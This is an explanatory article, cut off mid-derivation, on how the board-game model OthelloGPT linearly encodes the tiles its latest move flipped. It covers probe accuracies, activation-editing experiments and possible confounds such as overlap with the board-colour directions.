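# How OthelloGPT linearly encodes which tiles the latest move flipped

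## Othello, OthelloGPT and its linear map of the board

OthelloGPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear readout of the model's internal activations picks out the discs that the latest move flipped. They also found that subtracting the "flipped" direction from those activations changes which moves the model predicts.

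The result builds on an earlier one about how OthelloGPT encodes the whole board, and both are hard to understand without knowing the rules of Othello.

### The flipping rule

Othello uses an 8-by-8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns run from A to H and rows from 1 to 8, counted from the top. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty tile so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then turns over every disc in that line. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, if the new disc brackets lines in several directions, all of them flip. Flips do not cause further flips, because under World Othello's *Official rules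 for the game Othello* a disc turns over only if it lies in direct line with the disc just placed. A player who cannot flip anything must pass.

Black has four possible openings: C4, D3, E6 and F5. If Black plays D3, the white disc on D4 is trapped between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E5, so any legal reply must trap a black disc between E5 and the new disc. White has only three such moves: C5, which captures D5; E3, which captures E4; and C3, which captures D4 along the diagonal.

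If the black disc were on D3 but D4 had stayed white, C3 would be illegal, because the diagonal would have no black disc to capture. D2, D6 and F4 would become legal, since each would trap a black disc against D4. Missing this one flip therefore gives the wrong answer for four tiles on only the second move of the game. Anything that reliably predicts legal moves must account for flips somehow.

### A model that never sees a board

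Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT in *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether a sequence model memorises surface statistics or forms an internal representation of the process that generates its data. They generated 20 million training games of random legal moves and wrote each game as a sequence of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each playable tile (the four centre tiles are occupied from the start). The network has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and an internal width of 512. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

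The input contains no board, colours, rules or geometry. The vectors for D3 and D4 start out random and unrelated, so the model can only learn from training that the two tiles are neighbours. The training moves are random, so there is no strategy to learn. The best the model can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which is what *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes it as learning.

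On games outside the training set, Li and colleagues found that OthelloGPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To check for memorisation, they trained a fresh copy without any games that began with one of the four openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it could not have seen. A version trained on human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. The work on flips uses the version trained on random games.

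It is puzzling how the model computes the board. A programmer would store the board, update it after one move, and repeat. A transformer can't loop like this because it processes all positions in the move list in parallel, and each layer can draw only on what the layer below has computed for the current move and earlier ones. The model therefore can't start from the finished board after move 39 to compute the board after move 40. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60, but OthelloGPT has eight layers. During a game, a disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. Whether it changes depends on the colours of the discs in between, which earlier flips may have altered.

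### Reading the activations

For each move in the list, the model keeps a running vector of 512 numbers. This is the residual stream. As *MicroLens* (2026) puts it for transformers in general, every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. In OthelloGPT a layer does so in two steps:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

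The attention heads (Att) bring in information from earlier moves. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After layer 7, the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each playable tile.

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on these vectors while leaving the model itself alone. The linear kind is about as simple as a classifier gets. For a given tile it has three directions in the 512-dimensional space, one per possible state, and it computes

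$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where the rows of $W$ are the three directions. In effect, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the probe projects the activation vector onto each direction and picks the state with the highest score. Sixty-four such probes cover the board. A non-linear probe inserts a hidden layer between the vector and the answer.

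A strong enough non-linear probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and play out the game on its own, in which case its accuracy would reveal very little about the model. A linear probe is much less able to do this. It also has a practical advantage, which Nanda and colleagues stress. Because the residual stream is a sum, any linear reading of it splits exactly into contributions from individual heads, MLP layers and embeddings, which makes it possible to trace where a feature comes from. Neither kind of probe can establish by itself whether the model uses the information that the probe recovers.

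### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Their linear probes never got the error rate below 20%, compared with 27 to 29% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could find. Non-linear probes got the error rate down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

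In a series of blog posts in 2023, Neel Nanda showed that linear probes had failed because of how the tiles were labelled. He had found a neuron that responded to a certain pattern of black and white discs on one player's turns and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on the other's. The model predicts moves for both sides, and the rules for a legal move are the same for both once the colours are swapped, so which discs are black matters less for its predictions than which belong to the player about to move. Nanda therefore relabelled the tiles as MINE, YOURS or EMPTY from that player's point of view, and linear probes worked. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this an "egocentric" view of the board.

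The example game shows why the old labels hid the structure. After Black plays D3, it is White's turn, so the black disc on D4 is YOURS. If White replies C5, which flips only D5, the disc on D4 stays black but becomes MINE, because it is now Black's turn. Every turn, each disc that isn't flipped reverses its position along the model's mine-versus-yours direction in this way.

A linear probe cannot undo the reversal. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is MINE and −1 for one that is YOURS, and let $b$ be +1 when Black plays next and −1 when White does. A disc is black exactly when $m \times b = 1$. A linear probe can form only a weighted sum of these two features, $w_1 m + w_2 b + c$. The sum must be positive for black discs, where $(m, b)$ is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives $c > 0$. It must be negative for white discs, where $(m, b)$ is (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), and adding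 those gives $c < 0$, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can easily compute the product, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had been doing so.

He also had fairly direct evidence for the reversal. He trained one black/white/empty probe only on positions with Black to play and another only on positions with White to play. Both were close to perfect, and their colour directions were nearly the negatives of each other. A single linear probe for all positions has to average these directions, so they cancel.

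Nanda and colleagues then tested this systematically. They trained a probe for every layer on up to 3.5 million games, though about 100,000 samples turned out to be enough, and measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out games:

| Accuracy (%) after layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, MINE/YOURS/EMPTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
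| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

At the last layer, changing the labels raises a linear probe's accuracy from 74.4% to 99.5%. With the new labels, it is also more accurate than the non-linear probe at every layer. Always guessing the most common state of each tile at that point in the game gives 61.8%. The paper's other baseline, a linear probe on an untrained network, reaches 34 to 37%. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' error rates, which imply about 72% accuracy on much the same test, so the comparison between labels on the same trained model is safer to rely on.

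*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares linear probes on OthelloGPT's activations with linear decoders that receive only a record of who placed a disc where, ignoring every flip. With black/white/empty labels, the decoders reach an accuracy of 0.768 and the probes 0.745, so the probes recover nothing beyond disc placement. With MINE/YOURS/EMPTY labels, the decoders reach 0.808 and the probes 0.986. The gap of 0.18 comes from the model's computation of flips, and it appears in a linear readout only with these relative labels.

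Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven other language models on Othello, including some with different architectures, and took the results as further evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

### Where flips come in

Nanda's posts mention flips only as a lead to follow up. In one game he noticed that the MLP layers contributed strongly to the mine/yours reading of tiles the opponent had just captured, and he wondered whether MLPs compute when a tile changes colour while attention collects the results. He did not train a probe for flips. According to the 2023 paper's contribution statement, Nanda made the relative-colour finding and showed that simple vector arithmetic on the board directions can steer the model's moves, and Andrew Lee, who ran all the paper's experiments, discovered the linear representation of flipped tiles.

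As long as nobody passes, each move swaps the model's relative label (MINE or YOURS) for every disc already on the board except the ones it flips, which keep theirs. For example, before Black opens with D3, the white disc on D4 is YOURS from Black's point of view. The move turns it black, but White is now to move, so it is still YOURS. The other three starting discs switch labels, D5 and E4 from MINE to YOURS and E5 from YOURS to MINE. A tile the latest move flipped is therefore always YOURS, but many YOURS tiles have not just been flipped. After D3, the YOURS tiles are D3, D4, D5 and E4, and a probe for FLIPPED has to distinguish D4 from the other three.

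## Evidence from probes: reading flipped tiles from the activations

To separate D4 from the other YOURS tiles after Black plays D3, Nanda and colleagues trained another set of linear probes. These sort each tile into one of two classes, FLIPPED or NOT-FLIPPED. With only two classes the softmax reduces to a single comparison:

$$p(\text{FLIPPED}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_F - w_N)\cdot x}}$$

Here $w_F$ and $w_N$ are the probe's directions for the two classes and $x$ is the residual stream. The probe's prediction for each tile depends on the component of $x$ along a single direction, $w_F - w_N$. There are 64 such directions per layer, one for each tile, although the four corner discs can never be flipped because an opponent can't bracket them.

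The FLIPPED probes had the same training setup as the board probes, with a separate probe for each layer. Training used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and ended when the loss on 512 validation games stopped improving. The paper's code repository, *mech int othelloGPT*, has separate training scripts for the board and FLIPPED probes and includes the trained probes, so other researchers can reuse the directions without refitting them.

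### The scores

Few tiles flip on any one move, which makes accuracy nearly useless as a measure. Suppose a move flips two discs. A classifier that always answers "not flipped" gets 62 of the 64 tiles right, or 96.9%, without finding a single flip. A classifier that finds one of the two discs and wrongly flags one other tile also gets 62 right. The F1 score tells them apart:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

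$TP$ is the number of flips the classifier finds, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of flips it misses. The classifier that never reports a flip scores 0, and the other scores $2/(2+1+1) = 0.5$.

The middle column below gives the F1 scores that Nanda and colleagues report, as percentages. The last column comes from rearranging the formula, assuming that they pooled all tiles and scored the FLIPPED class.

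| After layer | F1 for FLIPPED (%) | Errors per 100 flips found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.76 | 68 |
| 1 | 85.75 | 33 |
| 2 | 91.62 | 18 |
| 3 | 94.82 | 11 |
| 4 | 96.44 | 7 |
| 5 | 97.13 | 6 |
| 6 | 96.82 | 7 |
| 7 | 96.3 | 8 |

Nanda and colleagues do not specify how they averaged F1 in their description of the probe. If they averaged the scores for FLIPPED and NOT-FLIPPED, always predicting NOT-FLIPPED would score about 49% rather than zero. The F1 for FLIPPED alone would then be roughly 51% after layer 0 and 94% after layer 5. Flips would still be easy to read in the later layers, but the result for the first layer would be much weaker.

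The first FLIPPED score presumably comes from the output of layer 0, although the paper heads its column $x^0$, which in its notation is the embedding, before any layer has run. The paper's board probe table uses the same column headings, and its 90.9% accuracy under $x^0$ must come from later than the embedding. A board probe that correctly names a tile's state has also correctly identified whether the tile is empty, yet before layer 0 the paper's probe distinguishes empty from occupied tiles only 76.8% of the time, rising to 98.9% after layer 0's attention heads. *From States to Dynamics* also supports reading the columns as layer outputs, since its own board probe has accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after layers 5, 6 and 7, close to the paper's 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5%.

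The errors fall by almost half with each of the first few layers, as one would expect if the model works out the flips and the board together. Whether the latest move flips a disc depends on the colours along a line, so a more accurate estimate of the board allows a more accurate estimate of the flips. Nanda and colleagues cite the rise in F1 as part of their evidence that the model refines its features from layer to layer.

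The decline after layer 5 is harder to interpret. The model might stop maintaining the flip information once it has used it, or its scores for the next move might start to displace that information. But the decline is only 0.83 points, and differences between separately trained probes might explain it. Sampling error alone probably doesn't, because the 1,000 test games contain tens of thousands of flips. The paper gives no error bars for the probe scores.

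### What else could produce a high score

The baselines for the paper's board probes include an untrained network and a guess at each tile's most common state, but the FLIPPED table has neither. This matters most for the early layers, because a good deal about which tiles were flipped can be inferred from the latest move alone. On the first move everything can be, since D3 always flips D4. Later in the game, a disc on A1 can flip only discs in row 1, in column A or on the long diagonal, and never the disc at the far end of a line, which leaves 18 of the 64 tiles as candidates. A simple table of how often each move flips each tile would therefore get an F1 score above zero, but nobody has published that score.

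Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* shows how much such a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. None of Baldwin's probes target flips, but one has a similar problem. He trained a version of OthelloGPT on games in which players favoured one corner of the board, and a linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% when trained on a model that had seen only unbiased games. A player who favours a corner leaves more discs there, so a probe can identify the corner from any good representation of the board, which accounts for most of the apparent success.

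Something the trained model computes in layers 1 to 5 makes flips much easier for a linear probe to read. F1 for FLIPPED rises by more than 22 points between layers 0 and 5. The name of the move is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it is available to the model from the start. Extra layers alone don't seem to help a linear probe, since the board probe on the untrained network is no more accurate after the last layer than after the first.

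Every tile that has just flipped is YOURS, but reading YOURS alone could not explain the FLIPPED probe's F1 of 0.97. *From States to Dynamics* examines 1,000 positions from roughly the first half of the game, each following a move that flipped exactly one disc. On average, the player who had just moved had about 12 other discs on the board, plus the one just placed. Flagging every YOURS tile would therefore find the flipped disc along with about 13 false positives, for an F1 of about $2/(2+13)$, or 0.13. Moves that flip more discs would raise this figure, but not to anywhere near 0.97. The FLIPPED and YOURS directions might still overlap, and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which uses the published FLIPPED probe, removes any such overlap before comparing what different attention heads write.

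A more serious alternative is that the probe combines two boards. Write $m_t$ for a tile's state after the latest move, with +1 for MINE, −1 for YOURS and 0 for EMPTY, and $m_{t-1}$ for its state one move earlier, each from the point of view of the player about to move. If nobody passes, a disc that doesn't flip changes sign, so the two values add up to 0. A disc that flips is YOURS both times:

| Tile after Black plays D3 | $m_{t-1}$ | $m_t$ | Sum |
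|---|---|---|---|
| D4 (flipped) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| D3 (just placed) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D5 and E4 (unflipped black discs) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| E5 (unflipped white disc) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Any empty tile | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flipped tiles are exactly those with a sum below −1.5, and a linear probe can compute this sum. If the residual stream linearly encodes both the current and previous boards, a FLIPPED probe will succeed even if the model never computes flips as a separate feature. This could happen because attention heads can bring in information from the previous move's position.

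A high F1 score is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about which tiles flipped, but much weaker evidence that the model has a dedicated FLIPPED feature. Testing whether the model uses the probe's direction requires interventions.

### Board probes as indirect evidence

*How High Is 0.6?* supplies the kind of baseline that the FLIPPED table lacks, though for the board. The best score of its decoders that ignore flips is the floor. The ceiling is 1, because the full list of moves determines the board. The paper then calculates how much of the gap between them the probe closes:

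$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor depends on which facts the decoder receives. It is 0.62 with only the tile's location and the move number. It rises to 0.66 when the decoder also receives the tile's distance from the latest move, whether someone played on the tile in the last four moves, and who did. With the full record of placements, equivalent to the board if no disc had ever flipped, the floor reaches 0.81. Much of that score comes from empty tiles, which are easy to identify from the record, and the floor on occupied tiles is only 0.65. The linear probe on OthelloGPT scores 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the 0.81 floor and a perfect score.

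However, the target is still the board, which reflects every flip since the start of the game, so the result doesn't show that the activations mark which flips the latest move caused. A comparable test for FLIPPED would give a decoder the latest move and the same record of placements, then compare its F1 score with the probe's.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks with OthelloGPT's architecture on variants of Othello. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and test for a legal move as Othello, but only the two outermost discs of a bracketed line flip. A move that brackets four discs therefore leaves the middle two unchanged. The network trained on this variant scored 0.988 at predicting legal moves, compared with 0.995 for the one trained on ordinary Othello, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect match to the correct probabilities.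 Linear probes again recovered MINE, YOURS and EMPTY. So the architecture can also learn to represent the board under a different flipping rule, and the board it represents depends on the rule used in its training games.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a single network on both games. Its board directions for the two games were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 would mean identical directions). The representations differed most at the tiles where the two rules were most likely to give different results. The probes covered only the board, but a FLIPPED probe on these networks would be informative because the same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but flip different tiles.

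*From States to Dynamics* comes closer to isolating the latest flip. It pairs each of its 1,000 single-flip moves with another legal move for the same player from the same position, chosen so that neither the new disc nor any disc it flips lies on a line through the tile the original move flipped. That tile is YOURS after the original move and MINE after the alternative. For a board probe on the output of layer 5, the difference between the MINE and YOURS logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax) shifts by 13.98 between the two moves, with an interval of 13.86 to 14.10.

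The game up to that point is identical in both cases, so earlier flips can't explain the gap. But the latest move differs, so part of the gap could come from a crude association between that move and the tiles it usually flips. Comparing the same move on two boards, one where it flips the tile and one where it doesn't, would control for that association.

The same paper tests whether moves that bracket no opposing discs, and so would flip nothing, can be detected without labels. Its detector measures the distance between the residual stream at one move and at the next, then checks whether the distances around a suspect move are unusually short for that stage of the game. It achieves an AUROC of about 0.76 for moves to empty tiles that bracket nothing, about 0.60 for moves to occupied tiles, and about 0.68 for all illegal moves together. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation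 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal move, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separates legal from illegal moves much better, with an AUROC of 0.94.

The steps may be shorter because a move that flips nothing gives the model less to update. But the detector also averages over the three moves after the violation, when the rest of the game may no longer fit the board, so the shorter steps could have another cause. Comparing legal moves that flip different numbers of discs would test the link to flips more directly.

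### Do the flipped directions share a map of the board?

So far each tile's direction has been a separate object: 64 tiles with three states each give 192 board directions, and nothing in an ordinary linear probe relates the direction for "D4 is YOURS" to the one for "D5 is YOURS". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* finds that they have a good deal in common. Its probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each tile, one vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map that turns the residual stream $x$ into a small matrix $B(x)$. The score for tile $s$ being in state $c$ is

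$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B(x)\, f_c$$

All the YOURS directions therefore share one vector for YOURS, and the three D4 directions share one vector for D4. With 52 numbers per tile and two per state, the probe reaches 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Generic compression of the linear probe to about the same size gives only 85% accuracy, so the division into tiles and states captures structure that the compression misses.

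The tile vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a tile's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances explain 54% of the variation in similarity between tile vectors, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same boards. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores the board in this factored form.

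The factorisation covers only MINE, YOURS and EMPTY, and no one appears to have published an attempt to extend it to FLIPPED. One could try this by keeping the tile vectors and the map fixed, adding a single vector for FLIPPED, and measuring the F1 score. A high score would mean one shared vector was enough to read flips anywhere on the board. A low score would be less conclusive, because a map trained only to recover the current board might discard the information about flips.

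## Evidence from interventions: subtracting the flipped direction

A probe can read a feature that the model never uses, which may be left over from an earlier step or only correlated with something the model does use. FLIPPED is an obvious candidate, because the legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board. After Black opens with D3, which flips D4, White has the same legal replies as if D4 had been black all along. Once the model has computed the board state, it can predict the legal moves without FLIPPED.

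To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change it while the model runs and look at what happens to the predicted moves.

### Making and scoring an edit

Li and colleagues designed this test for the board. They took a partial game, picked a tile, and defined an edited board that differed from the real one only at that tile. Then they changed the activations to match and checked whether the model's predictions fitted the edited board. Their method used gradient descent, which made repeated small adjustments to the residual stream until the non-linear probe reported the edited board. Nanda and colleagues replaced this with a single addition at each layer:

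$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the linear probe's direction for the tile's desired state (MINE, YOURS or EMPTY), and $\alpha$ scales the intervention.

If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the model's $N$ highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. The error count is the number of false positives (moves in the model's top $N$ that are illegal on the edited board) plus the number of false negatives (legal moves missing from the top $N$). Each illegal move in the top $N$ leaves out a legal one, adding two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at most 5% of positions had any error.

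The baseline is a null intervention, in which nothing is changed but the predictions are still scored against the edited board. This gives the error count for an edit with no effect.

### Board edits

Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 test cases of each kind:

| Average errors | Null intervention | Gradient descent with non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
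| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a linear direction removes about 96% of the errors for colour changes and 99% for erasures. Erasures contradict the model's input, since a tile that appears in the move list can never be empty. After the edit, the model still predicts moves as if the tile were empty.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* repeats both kinds of edit, using only cases where the edit changes the set of legal moves. Errors are again close to zero, even with several edits at once. But the experiment tries ten scales for each edit on each position, which makes success easier than with one fixed scale. Chawla and colleagues could also steer the board representation in their own networks using a fixed scale. The evidence that OthelloGPT uses its linear board representation is strong.

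### The FLIPPED edit

For FLIPPED, Nanda and colleagues picked a random tile from those the latest move had flipped and subtracted its direction:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, w_F$$

They then tested whether the model played as if that tile had not flipped. The opening move D3 flips only D4, so D4 is the only tile to choose. If the edit works, the model should treat C3 as illegal and D2, D6 and F4 as legal, while still treating C5 and E3 as legal.

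The edited board therefore has five legal moves. If the edit did nothing, the model's top five would be C3, C5 and E3 plus two moves with almost no probability. C3 would be wrong and at least one of D2, D6 and F4 would be missing, giving 2 to 6 errors. To score 0, the edit has to remove C3 from the top five and add all three new moves.

Subtracting FLIPPED reduced the average number of errors across the test cases from 1.686 to 0.486, or by about 71%. At least three quarters of the positions must have had no errors.

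This is a smaller improvement than the 96% for colour edits, but the test cases differ. The FLIPPED test uses only tiles that have just flipped, and its null count is lower. Some edits may only remove legal moves, and the model's top $N$ could then match the edited board by luck because the model gives all legal moves about the same probability. A fair comparison would apply an ordinary colour edit, from YOURS to MINE, to the same flipped tiles, but Nanda and colleagues do not report one.

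### Does the edit remove a flip or change a colour?

It is not obvious why subtracting FLIPPED works, because a tile can be YOURS without having just flipped, as D5 and E4 are after D3. If FLIPPED were only a label on a finished board, removing it from D4 would leave D4 black and C3 legal. Unless the model has a shortcut from flips straight to legal moves, the edit must somehow change the colour the model represents for D4.

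Subtracting the FLIPPED direction could affect the tile's encoded colour in two ways. Later layers might read FLIPPED and use it to set the colour, in which case removing it would stop the update. The 2023 paper suggests this explanation, which is the stronger claim. Alternatively, FLIPPED might overlap with the YOURS direction, so that subtracting it changes the colour directly.

Some overlap is likely. Since only YOURS tiles can have just flipped, a probe trained to find flips can improve its score by including part of the YOURS direction. Let $c$ be a vector of length 1 pointing from MINE to YOURS for the tile. The FLIPPED direction then splits into two parts:

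$$w_F = (w_F \cdot c)\,c + w_\perp$$

If $w_F \cdot c$ is positive, subtracting $\alpha w_F$ moves the tile towards MINE by $\alpha (w_F \cdot c)$, regardless of $w_\perp$. If $w_F \cdot c$ is small, a larger $\alpha$ can compensate.

The FLIPPED direction could overlap substantially with the current YOURS direction. The probe results do not rule out that a FLIPPED probe simply combines the current board with the previous one. If the model stored these two boards along perpendicular directions of equal strength, the FLIPPED direction would lie halfway between them, and its cosine similarity to the current YOURS direction would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

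Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that FLIPPED's overlap with YOURS might be enough to steer the board. They trained a network on both Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which players delete bracketed discs instead of flipping them. The board directions for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.67, but the Othello directions steered the DelFlank board nearly as well as DelFlank's own. The overlap with YOURS could therefore plausibly account for the whole FLIPPED result.

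Nanda and colleagues do not report the size of the overlap or a test with it removed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* removes the overlap only to compare attention heads, not to change the model's moves, and nobody else appears to have published that test. It should be fairly easy to run, since *mech int othelloGPT* includes the trained probes.

The test would be to subtract $w_\perp$ alone. If errors stayed near 1.686, the original intervention probably worked by changing the tile's current colour. If they fell to around 0.486, the model must use something in the FLIPPED direction besides the current colour. That would also be evidence against the two-board explanation, in which $w_\perp$ would carry the previous board. Subtracting it would then indicate that D4 was already black before D3, which would give the model no reason to treat D4 as white now.

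A careful version of this intervention would also remove the overlap with other tiles' probe directions. Baldwin found that editing A1 from white to black on his retrained model also turned B2 black, because the two directions overlap. The model then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move that the edit should not have affected.

Another control would be to subtract FLIPPED from a YOURS tile that has not just flipped, such as D5 after the move D3. If the subtraction edits the tile's colour, D5 should turn white. If it works by cancelling a flip, the model's predicted moves should barely change, because D5 has no flip to cancel.

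When Baldwin reversed whose turn it was in another experiment, the board reading changed only over the following layers, as the model recomputed the board for the other player. When he edited which corner a player favoured in a separate one, the board reading changed at once, and later layers gradually restored it. Researchers could track the board reading in the same way after a FLIPPED edit at one early layer. A delayed change in the tile's colour would support the update hypothesis, while an immediate one would point to overlap.

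### Editing one layer or many

The published FLIPPED result comes from the all-layer method, which subtracts the direction both while the model is still computing the board and after it has finished. A fall in errors can't show which subtractions mattered, so these explanations are harder to separate.

Nanda and colleagues edited many layers because the predictions changed only when they edited enough of them. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive in the residual stream, or that later layers may counteract the edit, which is called the hydra effect in language models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats a repeated edit as separate interventions, one per layer, and compares the residual stream to the model's scratch paper. It also points out that Li and colleagues edited only the last position in the move list, so attention can still bring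 back information about the real game from earlier positions.

Editing one layer is sometimes enough. In one of Baldwin's examples, a single edit after layer 3 changed the colours of two discs and gave almost perfect predictions, with little tuning of the edit's scale. He also ran about 28,000 tests in which he replaced the entire residual stream vector with one built from the board of a different game. This worked best after layers 3 and 4. After earlier edits, the representation of the real board mostly returned, and later edits destroyed other information the model needed to find legal moves.

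*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) also found that the model uses its linear board information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. If the model uses FLIPPED to update the board, a single-layer edit would have to come before the layers that make the update to have an effect. A later edit should do nothing once FLIPPED's overlap with YOURS is removed.

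### Late in the game

If OthelloGPT always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer where the probes classified all 64 tiles correctly and the first where the model's top $N$ moves were all legal. To get moves from the middle layers, they converted each layer's output to move scores in the same way the model converts its final layer's output.

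From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, increasingly so towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the tiles instead of all 64, or only the tiles that made each legal move playable. Late in the game there are few empty tiles, and each is more likely to be a legal move. They suggest that the model may be able to use simpler rules that don't need the whole board.

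The model still uses the board, though. On 1,000 positions after move 30, board edits reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112, or about 94%. The paper raises the possibility that the model makes a rough prediction with simpler rules in its early layers and uses the board to refine it later. The paper gives only one overall average for the FLIPPED edit, so it is unclear whether that edit works equally well at this stage.

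### Is there a second copy of the board?

Edits would also be harder to interpret if OthelloGPT kept a second copy of the board along other directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests for one in the output of layer 5. The researchers trained a linear probe for each tile on 50,000 games, and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 others. They then zeroed the activations along the two directions that separate a tile's three states and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, which is chance for three equally likely states.

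The new probe's 33% accuracy is evidence against a second linear copy, but it is surprisingly low. Even a probe with no information about the tile could score 61.8% by always guessing the most common state. The researchers may have averaged accuracy over the three states, in which case a constant guess would score 33%, or the new probe may have trained badly.

The same method could show how much of the original FLIPPED probe's F1 score of 0.97 depends on a tile's current colour, by removing the tile's MINE, YOURS and EMPTY directions and then training a new FLIPPED probe. Showing that the model uses the remaining information would still require an edit that changes the predicted moves.

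## Evidence from attention heads and neurons: how flips are computed and used

Subtracting FLIPPED changes the model's moves, but the published experiment can't show whether the model uses FLIPPED to update its board or the edit simply changes the tile's colour. Another way to find out is to examine what the attention heads and neurons that compute flips and colours take as input.

The flipped tiles are roughly the difference between one board and the next, but OthelloGPT has too few layers to apply these differences move by move. Nanda and colleagues therefore called FLIPPED a "hint" about how the model computes the board and did not claim to know the mechanism.

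### The simple case: empty tiles

Once someone plays on a tile, it is never empty again, so to compute EMPTY the model only has to check whether the tile appears in the move list. One layer of attention can do that.

When a head in layer 0 attends to an earlier move $m$, it multiplies that move's embedding by two matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Nanda and colleagues calculated this output directly from the weights:

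$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = \text{Emb}[m]\,V_h\,O_h$$

The vector that layer 0's attention writes when attending to a move has an average cosine similarity of −0.862 with the probe's EMPTY direction for the same tile, taken over the 60 playable tiles (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Attending to a move therefore writes something close to "this tile is not empty". This explains why the probe separates empty from occupied tiles almost perfectly as soon as layer 0's attention has run.

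A second check compared 4,569 partial games containing a chosen move with legal versions in which a different move replaced it. Which heads changed the EMPTY reading depended on who had played the move, because some heads attend only to one player's moves. Knowing who played a move is necessary for computing a tile's colour, but not for computing whether the tile is empty.

### From flips to colours without recursion

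A disc has the colour of whoever last placed it or flipped it. Suppose this last happened $k$ moves ago, with $k = 0$ for the latest move. If nobody passes, the players alternate, so an even $k$ means that the player who has just moved made the change and the tile is YOURS. An odd $k$ means that the tile is MINE. With +1 for MINE and −1 for YOURS, its state is

$$m_t = (-1)^{k+1}$$

An attention head would struggle to pick out only the most recent change, but it may not have to. Only the opponent can flip a disc, so successive changes to a tile come from alternating players. Let the changes lie $k_1 < k_2 < k_3 < \dots$ moves back, and suppose that attention gives a change $k$ moves back a positive weight $a_k$ that shrinks with distance. If each change votes for the colour it produced, the total is

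$$s = (-1)^{k_1+1}\,(a_{k_1} - a_{k_2} + a_{k_3} - \dots)$$

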